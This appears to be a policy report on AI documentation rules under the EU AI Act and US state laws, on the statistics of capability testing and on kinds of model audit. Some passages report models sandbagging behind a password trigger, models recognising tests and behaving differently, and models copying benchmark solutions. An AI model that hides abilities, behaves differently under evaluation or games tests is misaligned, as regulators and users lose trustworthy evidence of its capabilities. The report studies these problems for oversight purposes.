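Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that is roughly 8 × 10^22 operations, nearly the Commission's indicative figure for training an entire general-purpose model. The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

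In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, retraining revealed undeclared data that made up 5% of one segment. But Choi and colleagues say the method can't detect small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. A thousand novels, at about 100 million tokens, would make up less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token dataset.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts. A provider has to set it up in advance, so it can't verify models trained without it. It would be most useful for checking large claims, such as the total amount of data or the absence of a whole category of data.

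### Inspection under court order

A court can order a provider to disclose records that no outside test could replace. In September 2026, a federal judge in California questioned whether Meta had identified all the magazines it used to train its AI, because it had listed only nine issues over a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

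The judge's doubt doesn't prove the list is wrong, but the case shows why outside tests are a poor substitute for records. Anyone can compute token probabilities for the Llama models that Meta has released, so the plaintiffs could test articles from other issues. They would still need a good reference model and comparable articles that Meta hadn't used, whereas a search of Meta's files might settle the matter.

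Those files may no longer exist. On 19 October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of since-deleted data from shadow libraries, sites that distribute pirated books and papers. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Meta must also name everyone who decided to download two of these libraries or to use torrents, a method of sharing files between users. EconoTimes' *Meta Ordered to Identify Decision-Makers Behind Shadow-Library Downloads* (2026) adds that Meta must link each person to particular decisions and datasets, with approximate dates.

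Court orders are slow and expensive to obtain, and they cover only what is relevant to the case. For example, a photographer who hasn't sued has no right to see the files disclosed in a dispute over magazines.

### What each method can check

The table applies these methods to the EU's training-data summary.

| Field | What an outsider could show | What requires the provider's records |
|---|---|---|
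| Total size | Very little | Token counts after processing |
| Public datasets | Use of an unnamed dataset, through a collection test or extraction | Whether it exceeds the 3% threshold |
| Licensed and other private data | Use of a particular work | Who supplied it and on what terms |
| Crawled domains | Use of a site's text, through markers or a collection test | Who collected it, and where the site ranks by size |
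| User data | Possibly use of conversations that contain markers | Which services and users it came from |
| Synthetic data | Use of text from a model that watermarks its output | All other source models |
| Opt-outs | Use of a marker placed after the site opted out | Whether the provider took the text from that site or from a copy |
| Illegal content | Very little | Filter rules and removal logs |

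Checking the entry on synthetic data relies on a statistical watermark, in which a model slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which training on watermarked text was detectable even when it made up only 5% of the data. The company that holds the key could therefore find out whether a competitor had trained on its model's outputs.

Outside tests are most useful for contradicting a provider's denial. If a provider says it did no crawling and used no private data, finding a marker in its model that appeared only on one website is strong evidence that its account is incomplete. The tests are much less useful when the provider's answer is vague. OpenAI already says it crawled the web and used data from third parties, so detecting one newspaper's articles in GPT-5.5 would not contradict its summary. To show that OpenAI should have named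 the newspaper's website, someone would need the crawler's records of how much text it took from each domain.

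## What capability documentation must contain and who receives it

EU law requires providers to document how they built and tested a model, but regulators normally see this documentation only if they ask for it. Companies that build on the model should get a shorter version automatically. They have the clearest legal right to learn what the model can do, but the EU's official list of what they must receive doesn't include test results. The public relies mainly on system cards and on transparency reports, which California already requires and New York and Illinois will require from 1 January 2027.

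### Annexes XI and XII

The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires providers to prepare technical documentation that includes a model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The AI Office and national authorities can request it. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training process design, data, and the compute and energy used.

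The second part of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk and is the only part that mentions evaluation results. Providers must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and how they identified the model's limitations. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

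For other models, Article 53 requires evaluation results, but the annex has no entry for them. Providers should presumably include them because the annex is only a minimum. Neither text specifies which evaluations to run, so a provider that tested very little would have little to report.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give downstream developers enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the input and output formats, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. A company making software for hospitals could receive every item and still not know how often the model misreads a prescription. Article 53 should entitle the company to more than the list, but it doesn't define "a good understanding".

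### Who gets which fields

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each field for one or more of the AI Office, national authorities and downstream developers. The table fills in part of the form for the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, using the least precise figures the form allows.

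| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Not included |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Not included |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Not included |
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | Not included |
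| Checks for unsuitable or biased data | Yes | Yes | Not included |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required hardware and software | Not included | Not included | Yes |

A national authority that sees only "10^24" can't tell how close a model is to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, though the AI Office can. Annex XII requires providers to give downstream developers the number of parameters, but the form lets them give a range.

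The form has no field for capabilities, test scores or known limitations, though providers must report the energy used in training to two significant figures if they can estimate it. The closest field covers intended uses. The Commission recommends about 200 words for it and lets providers list prohibited uses instead.

The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* partly makes up for this. Providers that sign the Code agree to answer downstream developers' requests for further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. They must normally reply within 14 days but can still protect trade secrets. These requests help most if the developer already knows what to ask. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing any of the documentation.

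### The safety and security model report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a separate safety chapter for models with systemic risk, which the Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page describes as relevant to only a small number of providers. Under this chapter, a provider sends the AI Office a model report without waiting for a request.

The provider must explain in the report why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation (the prompting, tools and other methods used to bring out the model's best performance). The report also compares scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where applicable.

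The provider must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples could help officials tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, it refused, or the test software broke. The provider must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that decision.

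The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with the risk justification straight away. The provider must update the report if something materially undermines that justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

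Providers publish a summarised version of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. Downstream developers have no right to the full report, even though it covers much of what they would want to know about how the provider tested the model.

### State transparency reports

American state laws emphasize publication more than EU law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

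AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists seven items that every frontier developer must publish: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these describes how well the model works.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

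- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that gave thousands of patients slightly wrong medical advice would not meet this definition, so a developer could leave the problem out of its risk summaries. Developers also set their own thresholds for which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so two companies could reach different conclusions from the same test result.

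The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same items in transparency reports. It is slightly stricter about the safety framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase California's version lacks. The Illinois General Assembly's bill also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about models. Software could then collect and compare the summaries, but the format would not make vague claims easier to verify.

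Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws create a de facto national standard. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These prohibitions don't cover exaggerated claims about, for example, how well a model translates contracts.

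### What the capability clauses leave open

The table compares what the rules require providers to specify about a model's capabilities.

| Question | Downstream information in the EU | Model report under the Code | State transparency reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities? | "Capabilities and limitations", with no list | A general description, with detail on those relevant to systemic risk | For large developers, those relevant to catastrophic risk |
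| Tested how? | Not specified | Tasks, scoring and elicitation | A summary of the assessments, with no required method |
| When? | No test date | No explicit test date, but updates are dated | Release date only |
| On which version? | The form lists the versions covered | Scores compared across versions | Not specified |
| With which tools and safeguards? | Not specified | Scores across settings, and risks with and without safeguards | Not specified |

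These gaps matter because one model can produce very different results depending on how it is tested. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 70% of a set of programming tasks. The model might have had ten attempts at each task and a tool for running its code, while a downstream developer's product allows one attempt and no tools. The provider might also have tested an earlier version than the one it sells. The 70% figure would be accurate in each case, but the developer couldn't use it to predict how its product would perform.

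The Commission could close some of these gaps without new legislation. Article 53 lets it amend both annexes as technology develops, so it could add test conditions to the list for downstream developers. It can also set measurement methods for Annex XI to make documentation "comparable and verifiable", though the article mentions compute and energy in particular.

### A system card from September 2026

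Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm people. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, describes Fable as the same model with classifiers added and the card as over 200 pages long.

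When a model has two configurations, readers need to know which one produced each result. A high score for Mythos on a test of dangerous biology would show what the underlying model can do with fewer safeguards. A low score for Fable on the same test might only show that the classifiers blocked the questions. A regulator worried about stolen weights would care more about the Mythos result, while a company deciding whether to build on Fable would care more about the Fable result.

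Such details can easily go wrong. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June and listed several changes two days later. It corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and changed the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". A developer who relied on the first version might have chosen the wrong setting.

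In another correction, Anthropic added that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the evaluations, which used a virology test. State laws require large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, but don't make clear whether helping with a test counts as involvement or only running it.

Even a long card can leave out basic facts about a model. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the June models as undisclosed. Annex XII entitles downstream developers in the EU to some of this information, so they might learn more from Anthropic's private documentation than from the card.

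Other questions depend on the product. For example, a company making software for biology laboratories would need to know how often Fable's classifiers block legitimate questions from its own customers. It couldn't rely on an average across all users, because laboratory staff ask about pathogens far more often than most people do. The company could ask Anthropic for more information, but would still have to test the model on its own customers' questions.

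### Late and incomplete documents

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card. Meta released Llama 4 the following month without a technical report, as Stanford HAI noted. Neither company broke the rules described here, because those rules did not apply yet.

California now requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a frontier model, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. Under all three laws, giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could try to use this exception for an "experimental" release, but the argument would be weak if anyone could use the model for everyday work. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office could accept a delay about as long as Google's, but only if the office had already received an interim report.

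Judging whether the documents are complete is harder. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' public documents, collecting relevant passages for each measure. A matching passage shows that a company has described or promised something similar, but not that the company did it or would meet the final Code, published in July 2025.

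A comparison like this also can't show that a provider is breaking the Code, since a detail missing from a public system card may appear in the confidential model report. But outsiders can check the state transparency reports directly, because the law requires developers to publish every item. For instance, anyone can see whether a large developer has summarised the results of its risk assessments, but not whether the summary is accurate.

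### Withholding detail on dangerous abilities

Providers have good reason to withhold some details of dangerous-capability tests. A full account of a biology test could show a malicious user which steps in making a pathogen the model helps with most, and which prompts got past its safeguards. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, because later models might be trained on them. The Code therefore lets providers remove details that would undermine their safeguards, and the state laws allow redactions to protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

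These risks are much weaker grounds for keeping the details from regulators, who can receive them confidentially. The Code already requires providers to give the AI Office the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions, and the AI Act obliges officials to keep the information confidential and secure. Some risk remains because a collection of reports on the most dangerous models would attract hackers. The Office's small safety staff would also need time to read the reports.

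The state laws don't have an equivalent arrangement for transparency reports. A developer that redacts one must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the original for five years but doesn't have to send it to any official. The confidential summaries that go to California's emergency services office cover only internal use. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to see the unredacted documents.

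Safety is also a poor reason to withhold most of the information downstream developers need. A model's error rate on insurance forms or its accuracy in Portuguese wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but none of these laws explicitly requires providers to publish either figure.

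## Why a model's capabilities are hard to measure and state

A capability score means little without the conditions of the test, as the earlier example of a 70% score showed, and some of those conditions are easy to overlook.

When a model works as an agent, its score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that runs the model step by step and gives it tools. The Decoder reports tests by the research group Epoch AI on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of bugs from real software projects. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On a simpler test, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the settings.

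The computer running the test can also affect the result. Anthropic ran the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources, after finding that a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Evaluators may also use different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI uses only the 484 it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

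### Sampling error

Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. A different 500 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimates how far the score might be from the model's true average:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

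Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points, so the interval is about ±3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

Sampling error matters when a developer's safety framework ties requirements to a score. If the framework requires extra safeguards at 80%, a score of 78% on 500 tasks doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.4% to 81.6%.

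The formula is valid only if the tasks are independent. Many reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error tripled. A threefold increase would widen a margin of ±3.5 points to more than ±10.

Comparisons between models are less certain than single scores. If one model scores 80% and another 77% on the same 500 tasks, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about ±5.1 points when the two scores are treated as independent. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task instead, since models tend to fail the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to about ±3.6 points, which is still too wide to show that the first model is better.

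### Repeated attempts and rare failures

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed if someone keeps trying. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then over k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Either figure could appear in a system card as the model's success rate. The higher one matters more for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. The per-attempt rate matters more for a patient asking about a drug dose, who needs the first answer to be right. Reliability also falls quickly over a series of tasks, since a model that gets each one right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

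Repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent. A model that scores 5% might always solve five tasks in 100 and never solve the other 95, so its score would still be 5% after 50 attempts at each task. A provider therefore needs to measure the effect of repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the average score on one attempt.

Providers also differ in how many attempts they allow a model. The cybersecurity results collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) include OpenAI tests that count success within 12 or 16 attempts, an Anthropic test that allows eight, and many others that allow one. The headline percentages from these tests are therefore not directly comparable.

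Rare failures are hard to rule out. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. A clean record over 300 tests is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million requests a day. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n clean tests is 3 ÷ n. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests, and they would have to resemble real use. Tests that use ordinary questions provide little evidence about how the model responds to users who are trying to break its safeguards.

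### Elicitation and the word "cannot"

A provider that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs to find its best performance, which takes experiments with prompts, tools and budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes simply to raise the limit on tokens per attempt and let a model submit more than one answer. The researchers ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Most of the team work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body.

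| Benchmark | Usual published limit | Raised limit | Average gain from raising the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
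| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because scores started high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these tests when the token limit rises from 1 million to 10 million.

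Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised the model's score by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the software reported whether its answers were right. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so the results without feedback are less useful to someone who can't tell which submission that was. But a hacker can often tell by checking whether an exploit works.

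A test's token budget can determine whether a model seems capable of an attack. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could have accurately reported that no model completed it, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that no model was able to.

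AISI also estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure seems to be partly an extrapolation, because another AISI report gives the longest task in this set as 12 hours. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even that budget was too small to measure their best performance.

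Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Researchers study this by training a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples is an effective way to recover the hidden ability. These models are contrived, but the result matters for any provider that releases model weights, since anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them the same way.

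A claim that a model "cannot" do something is much harder to support than a claim that it can. One success shows that the model can do the task, as long as it didn't cheat, while a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the tools, budget and effort used in that test. A provider has a stronger case that its model lacks an ability if it gave the model a large budget, fine-tuned it on similar tasks and found that the score had stopped rising. Even then, an accurate statement would describe what the tester tried and leave out the word "cannot".

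Testers can also overstate a model's general ability if they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, because they may find prompts that suit those particular tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the EU, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks for the final test. The margin of error on a score of 80% then grows from ±3.5 points to ±6.4 with 150 tasks, or ±7.8 with 100. A small benchmark may not have enough tasks for both thorough elicitation and a precise score.

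### Whether the test matches the claim

A test can produce a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, tend to use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

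In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark creators deal with this problem. They used keywords to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. An AI model did the first screening of those, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and assessed 445 articles, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

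The reviewers had to make many judgements, and they agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them assessed separately. The review also covers only published research up to 2024, so it doesn't show whether companies' private tests are better. But providers often cite public benchmarks in their system cards, and those that do can't assume someone has already checked that the benchmarks are valid.

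METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the automated grading of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with the judgement of open-source maintainers, who would have to use the code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for the benchmark's tasks, without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug.

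The maintainers who reviewed the patches were inconsistent too, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had in fact adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR doesn't treat this gap as a limit on the models' ability, because the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism and newer models might do better. The comparison mainly affects what a provider can claim, because a model that passes the tests for 60% of these bugs may fix fewer than 60% of them.

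### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Faulty grading is one reason a model's capabilities are hard to measure. OpenAI audited 138 tasks its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

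The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were difficult for its model. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were invalid, and noted that the figure depends partly on how strictly reviewers judge. Even at that lower rate, invalid tasks can obscure a difference of a few points between two leading models.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, but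 the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes.

Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while contamination raises them by letting a model pass without working the problem out. A provider can't assume that these errors cancel out, because contamination differs from model to model. Two equally skilled models could get different scores because one had seen more of the answers in training.

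OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks.

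### Why "cyber capability" is more than one quantity

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a large improvement in the model's ability to find software weaknesses and to exploit them. Epoch AI examined the public evidence for each ability and reached different conclusions about the two.

The evidence on exploiting known weaknesses was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

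The gain in finding weaknesses was much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, after companies had begun using Mythos Preview to check their software. But Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the companies may have found more only because they were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

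Epoch AI found no benchmark that still separated the best models at discovering weaknesses in source code. Some older tests of exploitation had the same problem, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both close to the maximum score. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one companies received in April. People who thought the two models were about equal may have been right about the version of Mythos Preview they had seen.

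A regulator who read only that a model had "advanced cyber capability" could not tell whether it was good at exploiting known software flaws, finding new ones, or both. Better exploitation makes known but unrepaired flaws more dangerous, so companies need to install updates faster. Better discovery would put software at risk from previously unknown flaws, but it would also help defenders. A useful capability statement would name each skill and report the evidence for it separately.

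### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The prompt may contain clues that are unlikely in normal use, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar exam format. If a model is more cautious in a test than elsewhere, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it will be safe in use. Some diesel cars similarly had lower emissions in official tests than on the road, although engineers had deliberately programmed that difference.

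NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any case where a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could affect the results. Evaluators can search transcripts for such remarks, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. A provider can therefore report how often its model mentioned being tested, but a low figure doesn't prove that the model behaved normally.

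### What a rule could require

Most proposed remedies concern how evaluators report their results. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for running and reporting benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as voluntary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) add statistical models for estimating uncertainty and the difficulty of each question. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report, instead of a single number, a curve showing how the score changes with the budget.

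The EU's Code of Practice is already a step towards a binding standard for the providers that sign it. NAAIMES notes that the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. But the Code lets the evaluator decide what is sufficient to demonstrate them.

| Remedy | What a rule could require | Main difficulty |
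|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Model version, test date, tools, token limit, attempts and safeguards | Conditions differ between kinds of test |
| Error bars | Number of tasks and a 95% interval | Grouped tasks need a different formula |
| Stated elicitation effort | What the tester tried, and whether the score was still rising | Any fixed minimum would soon be out of date |
| Held-out tests | Some testing on questions the provider hasn't seen | Somebody must write, check and protect the questions |
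| Expiry dates | A new test after a set period or a major change | Repeating large tests is expensive |

The first two requirements would be the easiest to write into law, because a provider already has the information and an official could see at once whether it was missing. A claim that met both might read: "Version 2.1, tested on 3 September 2026 with safeguards off, solved 400 of 500 tasks (80%, 95% interval 76.5% to 83.5%). It had one attempt at each, a command line, no internet access and up to 10 million tokens per task." Another tester with access to the model and the tasks could repeat the test, and a clearly different result would be grounds for questioning the provider.

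A rule on elicitation should require disclosure rather than a fixed amount of effort. If a law had set a minimum budget of 2.5 million tokens, providers could have met it while missing much of what recent models can do. A requirement to state whether the score was still rising when the test ended would stay useful for longer. An official could then treat a rising score as a lower limit on the model's ability and ask for a longer test.

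Expiry dates could work in a similar way. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it, sooner than the six months the EU's Code normally allows between updates for the most capable models. A fixed date would therefore also need triggers, such as a new tool, a much larger budget or the discovery that a test had leaked.

Validity is much harder to regulate. A law can require a provider to explain why a test is relevant to its claim, but providers can easily write a plausible one. Judging the explanation takes someone who understands both the test and the work it is supposed to represent.

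Critics of mandatory testing can also point out that providers would try to raise their scores on any test named in a law. A provider could train its model on similar questions, which would raise the score without necessarily making the model better at anything else. The provider could also test many versions and publish only the best result. If ten versions each had a true success rate of 80% and each took a separate test of 500 tasks, the highest score would on average be nearly three percentage points above 80% by chance.

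Held-out questions address part of this objection. NIST (2026) has launched a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on data kept in a closed environment. This makes it harder for the test data to end up in training data, but secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the tasks and the grading code. An agency that kept its questions secret would need outside experts to check them in confidence, and could publish them once it stopped using them.

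The objection is strongest against a law that names a particular benchmark. A law could instead specify what providers must report and let an agency choose and replace the tests. Changing tests makes it harder to compare models over time, so the agency would have to run some models on both the old and new tests to link the scores.

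## What an independent audit examines and what access it needs

People use "audit" for at least four jobs: testing a model, verifying a claim the provider has published, checking whether the provider complied with a law or its own safety framework, and examining how the organisation works. The auditor needs different access for each, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four kinds of audit

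| Job | What the auditor receives | What the auditor does | Result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model and a set of tasks | Runs the tasks and tries to break the safeguards | Scores and examples of failures | A risk threshold, if anyone has set one |
| Verifying a claim | The claim and the records or test code behind it | Repeats the test or traces the figure to its source | Confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check | The claim itself |
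| Checking compliance | The law or framework and the provider's records | Compares each requirement with the evidence | A list of requirements met and missed | The law or framework |
| Examining the organisation | Decision records, security systems, incident logs and staff | Interviews people and follows how they made decisions | A judgement on whether the company's controls work | Good industry practice, which is still unsettled |

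Suppose a provider's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 80% of a set of hacking tasks. The provider tests a new model with a small token budget, reports a score of 70% and releases the model without the safeguards. Four auditors could then reach four different conclusions, all of them correct:

- A tester gives the model a larger budget and finds that it solves 85% of the tasks.
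- An auditor verifying the claim repeats the test under the stated conditions, gets about 70% and confirms it.
- A compliance auditor finds that the framework set no minimum budget, so the provider followed its own rules.
- An auditor examining the organisation reads internal messages and learns that managers cut the budget after an early run scored 83%.

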